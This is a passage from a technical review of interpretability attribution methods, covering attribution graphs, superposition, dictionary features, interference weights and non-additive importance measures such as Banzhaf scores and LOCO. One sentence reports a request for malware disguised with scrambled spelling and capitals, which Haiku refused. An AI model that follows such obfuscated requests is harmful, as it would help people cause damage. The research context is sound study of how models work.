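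A graph with frozen attention would leave out this role. The experiment shows that the feature can control the behavior, but steering against it is a stronger change than removing it, so the recovery doesn't measure the feature's leave-one-out effect. Goel and colleagues present the work as preliminary.

Researchers have since tried other ways to break attention into features. *Tracing Feature Circuits* (nuppal, 2026) replaces GPT-2's query-key, value and feed-forward computations with separate transcoders, then rebuilds each attention pattern from about 10 to 20 query or key features per token. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) instead looks for small sets of directions in which queries and keys align to produce high attention scores. It finds interpretable sets for categories of words and for features that bind pieces of information together.

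### Suppressed features and error nodes

A feature can also matter because it keeps another feature inactive. Haiku has "can't answer" features that it suppresses when it recognizes a name. Suppose a feature for a known person adds −4 to the input of a "can't answer" feature, and everything else adds 3. The total is −1, so the "can't answer" feature is inactive and has no node. If the feature for the person also promotes the right answer, the graph shows that role but not the suppression. Without the suppression, the input would be 3, and the "can't answer" feature might make the model decline to answer.

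Ameisen and colleagues can add an inactive feature to the graph if they already suspect that it matters. The edges into the feature then show why it is inactive. But adding it does not increase the influence on the output of whatever suppresses it, because an edge is proportional to its source's activation, and an inactive feature's activation is zero.

The harder problem is finding the right features among tens of millions of inactive ones. Ameisen and colleagues compared prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin" and focused on features that were active in at least one prompt of each pair.

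Error nodes also hide a feature's roles, because they have outgoing edges but no incoming ones. The graph therefore omits any path that would lead into one. In the example with F, suppose the transcoder failed to capture T2, and an error node supplied T2's 0.25 share of the output's input instead. F's influence would fall from 0.625 to 0.375, although the original model had not changed.

The amount lost varies by prompt. In the graph for a sentence ending in "telephone", 61 percent of the influence on the output traced back to the prompt's tokens through features, and the rest came from error nodes. With a separate transcoder for each layer, the share from tokens was 37 percent. In another case, a user asked Haiku to write malware but disguised the request with scrambled spelling and capital letters. Almost all the nodes on the disguised words were error nodes, so the researchers could not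 trace what had triggered Haiku's refusal.

Cross-layer features can also simplify real interactions. For the analogy "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders produced a path of seven "Copenhagen" features, which the cross-layer version combined into features at the first layer. The separate transcoders also showed "Copenhagen" and "Denmark" features reinforcing each other across layers, an interaction the cross-layer graph could not show. If the original model works that way, the cross-layer graph omits part of what those features do.

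### Later pruning and grouping methods

*Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models* (Yang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026), which traces a model that reads both images and text, uses a different rule for choosing what to keep. It drops every edge whose absolute value is below a small threshold. This preserves information about strength, since a weakly driven feature may lose all its inputs while a strongly driven one keeps its own. But it can penalize features whose influence is spread over many small edges. With a threshold of 0.01, a feature with edges of 0.009 to ten features that contribute to the same output would lose them all, while a feature with one edge of 0.02 would stay.

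In *DifFRACT*, Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) measured what such cuts remove. They traced individual features in FLUX.1, an image generator whose separate text and image streams exchange information through attention. Before pruning, the contributions add up exactly to the target feature's input, apart from a constant. The method explains this input instead of the feature's activation, so it also works when the target is inactive.

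Computing the incoming edges of every feature would take too long, so they expand at most 1,000 nodes per graph. They fold most of the contributions from unexpanded features into truncation-error nodes, which nearly preserves the sums but hides which feature each contribution came from. They then prune with the same 80 and 98 percent thresholds as Ameisen and colleagues, but never remove error nodes. Pruning reduced the number of nodes by a factor of about 2.4 and the number of edges by a factor of about 10, and raised the average relative error in the sums by about 4 percentage points.

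That figure is a useful check on the total, but roles can be lost even when the gap is small, because omitted positive and negative effects can cancel. The same can happen before pruning, when Mazur and colleagues combine all the positions where a feature is active into one node. They warn about this loss and record where each feature was active.

In *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, Birardi and Paulo (2026) group features by concept instead of relying on influence alone. They use each feature's responses to several related prompts to decide whether it represents, for example, "Texas" or the instruction to say "Austin". Grouping also helps when a dictionary splits one concept among several features.

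They tested the groups on Gemma-2-2B, using prompts that asked for the capital of the state containing a given city. For each pair of states, they suppressed the first state's features and amplified the second's to see whether the model would switch to the second state's capital. It did in 72.8 percent of 2,450 pairs. The switch occurred in 4.2 percent of pairs when they instead chose the most influential features, and in 0.7 percent when they chose features at random. They could adjust the strength of the intervention in all three methods.

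High influence was therefore a poor guide to which features would redirect the answer, probably because many influential features support any capital city rather than a particular one. Their influence scores can still be correct, because a feature can be necessary for an answer without determining which answer it is. The success rate of the concept groups also varied by subject, from 77.8 percent of pairs for questions about books to 18.9 percent for questions about painters.

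Reading graphs by hand remains slow. Birardi and Paulo cite a report that an experienced researcher needs about two hours per prompt. Meanwhile, in *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (December 2026) described how Anthropic's interpretability team had moved away from the larger goal behind the method, fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks, toward work likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The reasons include investigating misbehavior by current models and monitoring reasoning that they do not put into words. The team is also studying how models think at other levels of description.

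## Superposition and polysemantic units

Attribution graphs mostly score learned features instead of polysemantic neurons. Completeness fixes only the total of the scores, so either choice can satisfy it.

### Scores for a unit that carries two concepts

Suppose a is 1 when a text mentions cats, b is 1 when it mentions cars, and a network stores these two features in two units:

n1 = a + b

n2 = a − b

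The logit for "meow" is 0.5·n1 + 0.5·n2, which equals a. Because the network is linear and the baseline is zero, each unit's score is half its value.

| Text mentions | n1 | n2 | Score of n1 | Score of n2 | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cats | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Cars | 1 | −1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Both | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The scores add up to the logit in every row. But in the text about cars, n1 scores 0.5 for "meow" because of activity unrelated to cats. In the text about both, n2 scores 0 because the contribution of 0.5 from cats cancels the −0.5 from cars. So a mixed unit's score can overstate or understate what either concept contributes. Leave-one-out effects equal the scores in this network, so giving up the fixed total would not help.

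Scoring the two directions does help. The cat direction scores 1, 0 and 1 in the three rows, and the car direction always scores 0. This network has no superposition, so it has as many dimensions as features, and there is only one way to separate the concepts.

Input words can be as ambiguous as polysemantic units. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) gives the example of "Socrates" in the argument that Socrates is human, all humans are mortal, and therefore Socrates is mortal. A score for the word does not show whether the model responded to the name, to its function as a logical variable, or just to the capital letter.

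### Three features in two dimensions

With superposition, even someone who knows every feature's direction may be unable to tell which features are active. Take three directions of length 1 in a plane, at 120 degrees to one another:

w1 = (1, 0), w2 = (−0.5, 0.87), w3 = (−0.5, −0.87)

If three feature directions sum to zero, adding the same amount to all three activations leaves the network's activity vector h unchanged. For example, if the first direction is (1, 0), activations of (1, 0, 0) and (2, 1, 1) both give h = (1, 0).

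If an output is the dot product of h and w1, its value is 1. A feature's score is its activation times the overlap (dot product) between its direction and w1. That overlap is 1 for the first feature and −0.5 for each of the others.

| Activations | Scores | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 1 |
| 2, 1, 1 | 2, −0.5, −0.5 | 1 |
| 0, −1, −1 | 0, 0.5, 0.5 | 1 |

All three descriptions are complete, but they give the first feature all of the total, twice the total, or none of it. With activations of (101, 100, 100), the first feature would score 101 and the total would still be 1. Shapley values can't show which description to use either, because they divide the output among whatever features they are given.

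Intervening on h itself avoids the ambiguity. Setting the component of h along w1 to zero lowers the output from 1 to 0 under every description. But it also changes the readings along w2 and w3 from −0.5 to 0, so it does not isolate the first feature.

### What sparsity adds

To choose one description, sparse dictionaries usually require nonnegative activations, which rules out the last description in the table, and penalize the sum of the activations. That sum is 1 for (1, 0, 0) and 4 for (2, 1, 1), so the dictionary selects (1, 0, 0).

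The rule assumes that few features are active at once. In this plane, it fails only when all three features are active. If each feature is active on 1 percent of inputs, independently of the others, all three are active on one input in a million. If each is active on 30 percent, all three are active on 2.7 percent of inputs.

How much a failure matters depends on what the user wants to explain. Later layers read only h, so they can't distinguish (1, 0, 0) from (2, 1, 1) either, and the sparse description is enough to explain everything they do. But it can mislead about the input. Suppose three different words produced the activations 2, 1 and 1. Removing the second word would raise the output from 1 to 1.5, but the sparse description gives that word's feature a score of 0.

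Features in real text also tend to occur together. The standard account treats the overlap between directions as noise that the network must filter out. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) describes how a network could instead arrange correlated features so that the overlap reinforces the signal. Reading one feature then also picks up others that usually occur with it. In such a network, a rule that favors few active features might report one feature where the network combines evidence from several.

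A dictionary also assumes that one list of features suits every later computation. Suppose the direction for "piano" is a mixture of the directions for "heavy", "musical" and "wooden". Some later units might read "piano" to retrieve a fact, while others read "heavy" to compute whether a floor will hold. The second computation would then appear to depend on hundreds of features if the dictionary listed only objects, and the first would appear to depend on many if it listed only properties. A dictionary that included both objects and properties at full strength would count the same activity twice.

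### Dimensions are a separate budget

Superposition involves a limit of its own, which is easy to confuse with a limit on credit. Shi and colleagues give a formula for a feature's capacity, roughly the fraction of a dimension that it has to itself:

Ci = |wi|⁴ / Σ (wi·wj)², summed over all features j, including i

A feature at right angles to all the others has a capacity of 1. The three features at 120 degrees each have a capacity of 1 / (1 + 0.25 + 0.25) = 2/3, for a total of 2. Five directions spaced evenly around the plane have 2/5 each, again for a total of 2. The capacities can never add up to more than the number of dimensions, so the features share a limited total.

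Small networks trained to store and reconstruct artificial features show why sharing dimensions can help. When the features are sparse, these networks store more features than they have dimensions. Two features can occupy opposite ends of a single dimension, with a capacity of 1/2 each. One ReLU recovers the feature on the positive side, and another recovers the feature on the negative side. The features interfere only when both are active. Shi and colleagues note that as the features become rarer, this method recovers almost all their variation, whereas any purely linear method misses at least half.

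A feature's capacity does not limit its attribution score. When the first of the three features is active alone, its score for its output is 1, the whole total, although its capacity is 2/3. Rearranging the plane to fit five features would reduce that feature's capacity to 2/5, but its score when active alone would still be 1. Capacity is the same for every input because it depends on all the directions the network has learned, while the score depends on which features are active in a particular input.

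Giving a feature more roles doesn't use up capacity, because any number of later units can read the same direction. Errors in reading a widely used feature would harm several outputs, so training may favor storing it with less interference from other features.

### Feature splitting and absorption

Attribution scores for learned features can be misleading even when the dictionary reconstructs the network's activity exactly. One cause is feature splitting, in which a larger dictionary replaces a general feature, such as "dog", with narrower ones, such as "dog in a story" and "dog in a veterinary report". Within one text, the active replacement can still receive the full score of 1. But if 60 percent of the texts about dogs are stories and the rest are reports, the replacements average only 0.6 and 0.4 across those texts, so they rank lower than "dog" did. Splitting can also hide a feature's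 multiple roles. If "dog" promotes "barked" in stories and "vaccine" in reports, each replacement has only one of these roles.

In feature absorption, a specific feature takes over the work of a general one. Let "animal" and "dog" have directions of length 1 at right angles, and suppose that the network's activity for a text about dogs is the sum of both. An output that reads the "animal" direction, such as a logit for "alive", equals 1. Two dictionaries reconstruct this activity perfectly:

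| | Active features | Penalty | Score of "animal" | Score of "dog" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate directions | "animal" and "dog" | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| "Dog" includes "animal" | "dog" | 1.41 | 0 | 1 |

The penalty is each feature's activation times the length of its direction, summed over the active features. It is lower for the second dictionary, because dogs are always animals and one combined direction adds less to it than two separate ones. The "animal" feature is then inactive for dogs but may still be active for animals that have no feature of their own. A user who saw the feature score 0 on a text about dogs might wrongly conclude that the model had not represented the dog as an animal.

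Both dictionaries are complete, and in both the leave-one-out effect of each feature equals its score. The distortion comes from the sparsity penalty.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists several failure modes of sparse autoencoders, a common kind of sparse dictionary, including splitting, absorption, duplicate features and features that change when the training seed changes. If two duplicate features have the same direction and each carries half the activation, each gets half the score a single feature would get, and a cutoff may remove both.

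Dictionary size is part of the problem. Zhang and Wang point out that a dictionary with more features than there are concepts must leave some features unused or assign several to one concept, while one with too few must miss some concepts or combine them. Researchers at Goodfire, an interpretability company, expect that breaking a network's weights into components instead will avoid splitting. This approach requires that any combination of the components an input doesn't need can be removed.

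### Interference weights

Even a perfect dictionary leaves some misleading connections. Researchers often describe a network by its virtual weights, which are the direct connections from each feature to each later feature or output. In the 120-degree example, suppose the network needs three outputs that each copy one feature. Ideally, each feature would have a weight of 1 to its own output and 0 to the other two. But the feature directions overlap, so the weights to the other two outputs are −0.5. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) calls such unwanted connections interference weights.

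Interference between features affects attribution scores. With activations of 1, 0.6 and 0, the first output is 1 − 0.3 = 0.7, and the second feature scores −0.3 for it. Completeness requires this score, and it accurately describes what the network did. But each feature now affects three outputs, although the task gave it only one, so superposition can make a feature with one role look like it has several.

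Olah and colleagues trained small networks to compress 100 features into 20 dimensions. When they trained two networks from different random starting points, the useful weights agreed but not the interference weights. In a more complex network, with 128 features in 16 dimensions, useful and interference weights overlapped in size, so removing small weights would not separate the two kinds. The researchers describe these results as very preliminary. They say a main reason for developing attribution graphs was to avoid interference weights. A graph for one prompt leaves out connections between features that are never active together.

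In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) found interference weights in a one-layer language model with 2.9 million parameters. To complete "ACETYLCHOLINE", the model must predict "E" after "IN". The largest direct weight from "IN" instead promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Whenever this weight affects a prediction, it makes the prediction worse.

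They measured two properties of each weight. Helpfulness is the average rise in the model's loss when they remove the weight, so it is a leave-one-out effect on accuracy. Effectiveness estimates how much the weight changes the output probabilities:

effectiveness = ½ × average over the data of Varp(a)

where a lists the weight's contributions to all the logits and Varp is their variance, weighted by the output probabilities p. A contribution that raises every logit equally has no variance and therefore no effectiveness. The "utions" weight was about a thousand times less effective than the best weights from "IN". Ranking by effectiveness moved "E" up to second place, behind "T", which is more common after "IN".

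The model has about 331 million virtual weights. Removing the least effective 70 percent raised the loss by only 0.01, and removing 85 percent raised it by 0.07. In a sample of 1,111 weights, the most effective were almost all helpful, but those in the middle of the range were a mix of helpful and harmful. In a larger sample, however, 47.6 percent of weights were at least slightly helpful on average, so a version that kept every helpful weight would still have far more weights than the original model has parameters.

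Large weights can also be misleading when their effects cancel. One feature in the model is active on line breaks in computer code, yet its largest positive direct weights come from positions in the text. Position also affects the feature through attention, and the two contributions almost cancel, leaving a roughly constant amount. Scoring only the direct route would greatly overestimate the importance of position. The most useful weights were negative ones from spaces and similar tokens, which keep the feature inactive on those tokens.

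### A test with known interference

A network built with known connections offers a more direct test of attribution methods. *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method that learns its scores by gradient descent. At each training step, the method draws a random number k and builds a soft mask that mostly keeps the k components with the highest current scores. It replaces the activity of the others with activity from a different input, then adjusts the scores to reduce the resulting loss. Because k varies, the scores form a ranking that works for small and large sets of components.

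Adding the same number to every score changes nothing, so the total of the scores has no meaning. The mask's values, however, add up to k, so raising one component's value means lowering others. A useful component can therefore rank low if another does the same job.

For the test, Arora and colleagues used a version of the 128-feature network. The correct connections fall into eight blocks of 16 inputs and 16 outputs, and each connection within a block exists with a probability of 0.1, so on average about 205 of the 16,384 virtual weights should be nonzero. The network has to pass all 128 inputs through 16 dimensions, which creates interference among the other virtual weights. Arora and colleagues scored the virtual weights with their own method, with the heuristics that Olah and colleagues had tried, and with expected gradients, a randomly sampled version of integrated gradients.

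Matryoshka attribution and expected gradients were far better than the heuristics, which included the size of the weight and how often its two ends were active together. Expected gradients was best at finding the true connections, while Matryoshka attribution was best at choosing which weights to keep when the rest were set to zero. At some sizes, the reduced network had a lower loss than the intact one because zeroing the other weights removed harmful interference.

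This is good evidence that attribution can separate useful weights from interference when the features are known. It doesn't show that a fixed total hinders this, since expected gradients approximates a complete method and recovered the true connections best. The comparison covers only one kind of artificial network, and in real networks the true features aren't given in advance.

The learned ranking had a clearer advantage in language models. On a public benchmark that measures how well a model performs with only its highest-ranked connections, Matryoshka attribution averaged 5.6, while the next best entry averaged 1.95. On a second measure, which rewards small sets of components, Matryoshka attribution sometimes did slightly worse than integrated gradients.

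None of these experiments varied how many roles a feature had and measured the effect on its score. The 128-feature network would suit such a test because each input feeds 1.6 outputs on average, and about a fifth of the inputs should feed three or more. Researchers could compare scores across inputs with different numbers of roles while keeping the strength of each connection similar.

Zhang and Wang offer some indirect evidence. In hundreds of sparse autoencoders, they measured each feature's dominance, its share of all feature activation on an input. These shares add up to 1. In dictionaries of 4,000 to 128,000 features, the ten most frequently active features accounted for a median of 7.8 percent of the activation. The most dominant features were also harder to interpret and more often redundant.

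If some dominant features are hard to interpret because they serve several purposes, multi-role features may tend to receive large rather than small shares of the attribution total. But dominance measures a feature's activation, not its contribution to an output, and a feature can be hard to interpret for other reasons.

### Attribution with separated features

Two medical studies tried to improve explanations by separating features first. Park, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Resolving superposition in AI for interpretability and cross-modal alignment in patient-neuronal images*, trained an image classifier on over 100,000 microscope images of neurons grown from human stem cells. The neurons came from healthy people and from people with one of three mutations linked to Parkinson's disease. A simple classifier using the network's internal activity identified the correct group 90.3 percent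 of the time.

The network has 512 feature maps, each recording where in an image a filter is active. Some maps respond to both mitochondria and lysosomes, two different cell structures. Park and colleagues argue that this overlap makes Grad-CAM unreliable. Grad-CAM gives each map a single weight, based on how sensitive the output is to that map, and adds the weighted maps into a heatmap. A map that responds to both structures would therefore highlight both, even if only one mattered to the output.

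Sparse autoencoders of several sizes were trained on the network's activity. The first row of the table is for a small autoencoder that stands in for the original network.

| Dictionary size | Sparsity penalty | Active features | Variation not reconstructed | Accuracy | Overlap between directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 50 | 4.9 | 34% | 89.2% | 0.160 |
| 4,096 | 200 | 13.2 | 24% | 89.5% | 0.099 |
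| 4,096 | 3,200 | 2.9 | 72% | 88.2% | 0.052 |
| 8,192 | 800 | 9.8 | 30% | 89.9% | 0.104 |

The resulting features often matched single structures, such as the envelope around the nucleus. But the researchers made these maps with the highest penalty, which left 72 percent of the variation in the network's activity unreconstructed. Accuracy fell by only two percentage points, so the features kept most of the information about the diagnosis. A complete explanation of the original network would still need an error term for whatever the missing activity contributed.

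The larger dictionary also improved predictions of how many cells had died, which the network was not trained to predict. For one mutation, the explained variation rose from 28.8 to 34.5 percent, although some of this gain may come from using 8,192 features instead of 512. The case against Grad-CAM is still inferred from the mixed maps, because the main results do not compare its heatmaps before and after separation.

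In *A Monosemantic Attribution Framework for Stable Interpretability in Clinical Neuroscience*, Mamalakis, Azevedo and colleagues (2026) compared attribution scores for a language model's own units and for sparse features. The model distinguishes patients with Alzheimer's disease from healthy controls. They measured how much the scores changed when the input changed slightly, so a lower number means more stable scores. For patients, multiplying each unit's activation by its gradient gave 5.61 with the model's own units and 5.63 with sparse features, so separating the features made almost no difference.

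The researchers also trained a second network to combine several attribution methods. It scored 5.05 with the original units and 1.62 with sparse features. The sparse features helped with this network, but its training rewarded stability directly. Stable scores can be consistently wrong, so the result doesn't show that the explanations became more accurate.

### Low scores and claims of absence

A low score shows only that, with this baseline and this set of units, the unit made little net contribution to this output on this input. The unit may still play a part. In the first example, n2 scores 0 for "meow" because its two contributions cancel, and the absorbed "animal" feature scores 0 although the output depends on the activation along its direction.

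Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, for complete and linear methods, a score near zero can't even rule out a strong response to small changes. Arora and colleagues note that this theorem does not cover their method, which optimizes a goal the user chooses and produces only a ranking. But a low rank shows only that a component adds little toward that goal once the higher-ranked components are in place.

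Different methods can also disagree about the same component. GPT-2 Small can work out which of two people receives something, and earlier research had identified attention heads involved in this task. Matryoshka attribution and AttnLRP gave one of them, head 6 in layer 9, a high score. Integrated gradients ranked it among the lowest, and so did a leave-one-out test, which replaced only that head's activity with its activity on another prompt. Other heads may compensate when this one changes, so a small leave-one-out effect doesn't prove that the head has no role in the task.

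To make a stronger case that a unit plays no part in the task, researchers would need to show that changing it has little effect across many relevant inputs, even when they also change possible substitutes. They would also have to let attention weights and normalization scales respond to the change. Even then, the claim would apply only to the outputs and kinds of input they tested.

A high attribution score shows that a neuron contributed, but not which concept was responsible, so it can't establish that the neuron means X. Activation examples can mislead too. Zhang and Wang imagine a feature that responds to both Socrates and Los Angeles, but only on about 0.01 percent of tokens. About 90 percent of random 1,000-token samples would contain neither, so testing on them could not reveal that "Socrates" was an incomplete description. Testers need to find examples that activate the feature strongly,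 including ones that the description fails to predict.

A good description of a feature does not show that the network uses it. Shi and colleagues report that sparse autoencoders whose directions had barely moved from their random starting values scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on several standard evaluations. They rank claims about features by the evidence each one needs. Detecting a concept in a network's activity supports only a weak claim, while a claim about the feature's part in the computation requires changing the feature and measuring how the network's behavior changes.

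## Importance measures whose scores need not add up

Completeness treats an output as a quantity to be divided among the inputs. Philosophers have questioned the same idea about responsibility, and statisticians use several importance measures whose scores can add up to more or less than the whole. Without a fixed total, some features get more credit, but others can get even less.

### Do contributions have to add up?

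One person's responsibility for an outcome need not shrink because someone else is also responsible. People often talk as if every outcome came with a fixed amount of responsibility to divide, which the philosopher Alex Kaiserman calls the pie fallacy. Suppose two assassins shoot a victim at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have killed the victim. Each assassin is as responsible as a lone assassin would have been.

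Kaiserman reaches a different verdict if the victim was so hardy that one bullet would not have been fatal, but two were. Each assassin is then less responsible than a lone killer, because neither shot was enough. The reduction would be the same if the other bullet had come from a gun that went off by accident, so it doesn't come from sharing blame with another person.

The argument only partly carries over to causal contribution. Moral responsibility also depends on whether people acted freely and could foresee the result, conditions that don't apply to a pixel or a word. Kaiserman's own theory of causal contribution has a fixed total, but only for causes that produce an effect together. *Causal Contribution in War* (Beebee and Kaiserman, 2020) applies the theory to a car crash that needed both a drunk driver and a rainstorm. If the probability of a crash was 0.9 given the drunkenness and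 0.2 given the rainstorm, the drunkenness contributed 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.2) = 0.82 and the rainstorm 0.18.

The table shows the results of applying this theory and two attribution methods to the shootings, assuming that the two shots are equally dangerous. Death counts as an output that rises from 0 to 1.

| | Either bullet kills | Both bullets needed |
|---|---|---|
| Kaiserman's theory | 1, 1 | 0.5, 0.5 |
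| Leave-one-out effects | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Shapley values | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |

Kaiserman's theory measures how close each shot came to being enough for the death, while leave-one-out effects measure whether the death depended on that shot. Neither method's scores have the same total in both cases, and a shot gets more credit in one case under Kaiserman's theory but in the other under leave-one-out. The pie fallacy is therefore a good reason to doubt that contributions must sum to the whole, but it doesn't show what should replace the shares.

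Baron, Beebee and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Did Each of the Authors of This Paper Causally Contribute*, deny that causation comes in degrees, partly because ranking causes by necessity can conflict with ranking them by sufficiency. In their example of a forest fire, oxygen was more necessary than the lightning, since another spark might have started the fire, but the lightning came much closer to being sufficient. They see no principled way to choose between the two rankings.

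Illari, Lagnado and Kleinberg (2026), in *Degrees of Token Causality*, reply that degrees can be useful without a single correct measure. One map of the causes of obesity has 108 factors and about 300 links, and a list that long, without degrees, doesn't help anyone decide what to change. They also cite experiments in which people rated how much each member of a cooking team had caused its success. When the team needed only one high score and three members achieved one, participants gave each of the three less credit than they gave a member who was the only one to succeed. So people do seem to divide a fixed total of credit, even in cases like the one where either bullet kills. But Illari and colleagues agree with Baron and colleagues that degrees of causation cannot settle degrees of moral responsibility.

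Some effects can clearly be divided among their causes. Sober (2010), in *Apportioning causal responsibility*, asks whether a particle's acceleration is due more to gravity or to electricity. This question has an answer because separate laws give the two forces, and forces add. If gravity pulls with 3 newtons and electricity pushes the same way with 1, gravity accounts for three quarters of the acceleration. But many causes interact instead of adding, and the question may then have no answer. A field 4 meters long and 3 meters wide covers 12 square meters, but it makes no sense to ask how many of them are due to its length.

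This is the most useful distinction for neural networks, whose inputs often interact. When they do, any method with a fixed total needs a convention for dividing their joint effect among them. The measures below handle the joint effect differently.

### Banzhaf scores

The Banzhaf score averages an input's marginal contribution over all groups of the other inputs, and gives every group the same weight:

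βi = (1 / 2^(n−1)) × Σ [v(S with i) − v(S)], summed over all groups S that exclude i

Suppose an output is 1 only when all three of its inputs are present. Adding an input changes the output for only one of the four combinations of the other two, so each input scores 1/4 and the total is 3/4. If the output needs any two of the three inputs, adding an input changes it for two of the four combinations, so each input scores 1/2 and the total is 1.5. The Shapley value is 1/3 per input in both cases.

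When an output requires all ten of its inputs, each input has a Banzhaf score of 1/512 and a Shapley value of 1/10. The ten Banzhaf scores sum to about 2 percent of the output, although removing any one input would eliminate it. A measure without a fixed total can therefore understate an input's importance far more than one with a fixed total.

Shapley and Banzhaf scores differ less for small groups of features. *Rigorous Feature Importance Scores based on Shapley Value and Banzhaf Index* (Huang, Létoffé and Marques-Silva, 2025) bases both scores on the same value function, which counts the small changes to an input that could no longer alter the classification if certain features stayed fixed. Its worked example has three features and seven such changes, each altering two features. Under both measures, the two features altered by a change each get half the credit for it, so the three features'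 totals are 2.5, 1.5 and 3, apart from a constant factor. If a change altered three features, each would get 1/3 of the credit under Shapley and 1/4 under Banzhaf.

Naudot, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *Dimensions of Power*, compare these measures systematically and look for games in which a measure gives every player a score of zero even though the players affect the value. In one, the value is 1 when one or two of three players are present, and 0 when none or all are. The Banzhaf scores and Shapley values are all zero because each player adds 1 when joining the empty group and subtracts 1 when joining the other two, while each leave-one-out effect is −1. In another game, the value is 1 only when player 2 or player 3 is alone. All the leave-one-out effects are then zero, but the Shapley values are −1/3, 1/6 and 1/6.

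Shapley and Banzhaf scores cannot fail this completely if adding a player never lowers the value and the value is not always zero. To guarantee a nonzero score, leave-one-out effects need the stronger condition that every added player raises the value.

### Marginal contribution importance

Attribution scores usually explain one output for one input. Statisticians more often ask how much a feature helps predict an outcome across a whole population. In that setting, v(S) measures how well the features in S predict the outcome.

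Catav, Ernst and colleagues (2020), in *Marginal Contribution Feature Importance*, score a feature by the largest gain it brings to any group:

MCI(i) = max over all groups S of [v(S with i) − v(S)]

Catav and colleagues derive this formula from three requirements. A feature must score at least as much as it adds to predictive value when all the other features are present. Removing other features from the dataset must never raise its score. And the scores must be the smallest that satisfy both conditions. The sum of the scores is always at least the predictive value of the full set, a property they call super-efficiency.

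Their motivating example has three binary features, each on half the time. The outcome occurs when f1 is on and at least one of f2 and f3 is on. The value of a group is the information it gives about the outcome, and all three features together give 0.95 bits. The table shows each measure's scores for this dataset and for a version with three extra copies of f1. In the second column, the first number is the score of each of the four copies.

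| | f1, f2, f3 | f1 (each copy), f2, f3 |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley values | 0.65, 0.15, 0.15 | 0.15, 0.18, 0.18 |
| Banzhaf scores | 0.65, 0.15, 0.15 | 0.08, 0.20, 0.20 |
| Gain when added last | 0.75, 0.25, 0.25 | 0, 0.25, 0.25 |
| Gain when used alone | 0.55, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.55, 0.05, 0.05 |
| Marginal contribution importance | 0.75, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.75, 0.25, 0.25 |

With Shapley values, copying f1 moves it from first place to last. Catav and colleagues point out that this could mislead a scientist who suspects one biological mechanism and measures many proteins related to it, because each protein may then look less important. The Banzhaf scores of the copies fall even further, so the fixed total can't be the only cause. Scores fall under both measures because they average over groups that already contain a copy, whereas the largest gain comes from a group that doesn't.

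Catav and colleagues tested this on 50 genes from 571 breast cancer patients. The task was to predict which of four subtypes each patient had. They fitted a separate model for each group of genes and sampled 32,768 random orders. One test measured how well each ranking agreed with existing knowledge of breast cancer genes, where 1 is perfect. The other added three copies of the top-ranked gene and measured how much the ranking changed, where 0 means no change.

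| | Agreement, top 3 | Agreement, top 10 | Agreement, top 20 | Change, top 3 | Change, top 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal contribution importance | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| Shapley values | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.13 |
| Gain when used alone | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Gain when added last | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.12 | 0.17 |

Before the gene BCL11A was duplicated, Shapley values and marginal contribution importance produced similar rankings of the top ten genes. Afterwards, BCL11A fell in the Shapley ranking and the third-place gene rose to first. This is clear evidence that Shapley rankings are sensitive to exact copies. The case for marginal contribution importance is weaker, because scoring each gene by itself did equally well at the top of the list and takes far less computation. Catav and colleagues suggest that the genes in this dataset have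 no strong joint effects, which the simpler score would miss.

They also argue that the right way to treat correlated features depends on what someone wants to explain. If a model uses only one of two correlated genes, an engineer checking the model needs to know which one. A scientist studying the disease may care equally about both, since they carry the same information. Marginal contribution importance suits the scientist but would mislead the engineer by giving a high score to a gene the model ignores.

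The measure also has practical weaknesses. There are too many groups to check them all, and sampling gives only a lower bound on the largest gain. When the values are estimated from limited data, taking the maximum favors groups whose gains were inflated by chance. The formula also assumes that adding features never reduces the value, which may not be true for a single output. In the agreement function discussed earlier, an input's gains are −1 and +1, so taking the maximum ignores the −1.

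### Leave-one-covariate-out

Leave-one-covariate-out, or LOCO, compares the best prediction from all features with the best prediction from all except one:

LOCO(j) = average of (μ(X) − μ₋j(X))²

Here μ(X) is the expected outcome given every feature, and μ₋j(X) is the expected outcome given every feature except j. The score equals the increase in average squared error when feature j is missing. For LOCO, the analyst fits a new model without feature j, whereas the leave-one-out effect keeps the original model fixed. The new model can learn to rely on substitutes for j.

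In a linear model, a feature's LOCO score is the square of its coefficient times the part of its variance that the other features can't predict. A feature with a coefficient of 2 and a variance of 1 scores 4 if it is independent of the others, 4 × 0.19 = 0.76 if it has a correlation of 0.9 with one other feature, and 0 if another feature is an exact copy of it.

Verdinelli and Wasserman (2023), in *Feature Importance*, call this correlation distortion, but argue that it affects Shapley values too. Suppose ten features with a variance of 1 are always equal. If the outcome is the first feature, LOCO is 0 for all ten, and each has a Shapley value of 0.1. If the outcome is instead the sum of the other nine, its variance is 81 and the first feature has a Shapley value of 8.1, although it isn't in the formula for the outcome.

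That is a mistake only if one reads the score as a description of the formula. No one could tell from data which of ten identical features the outcome depends on, and the first feature predicts it as well as any other. Still, the example shows that dividing the shared part equally doesn't remove the effect of correlation.

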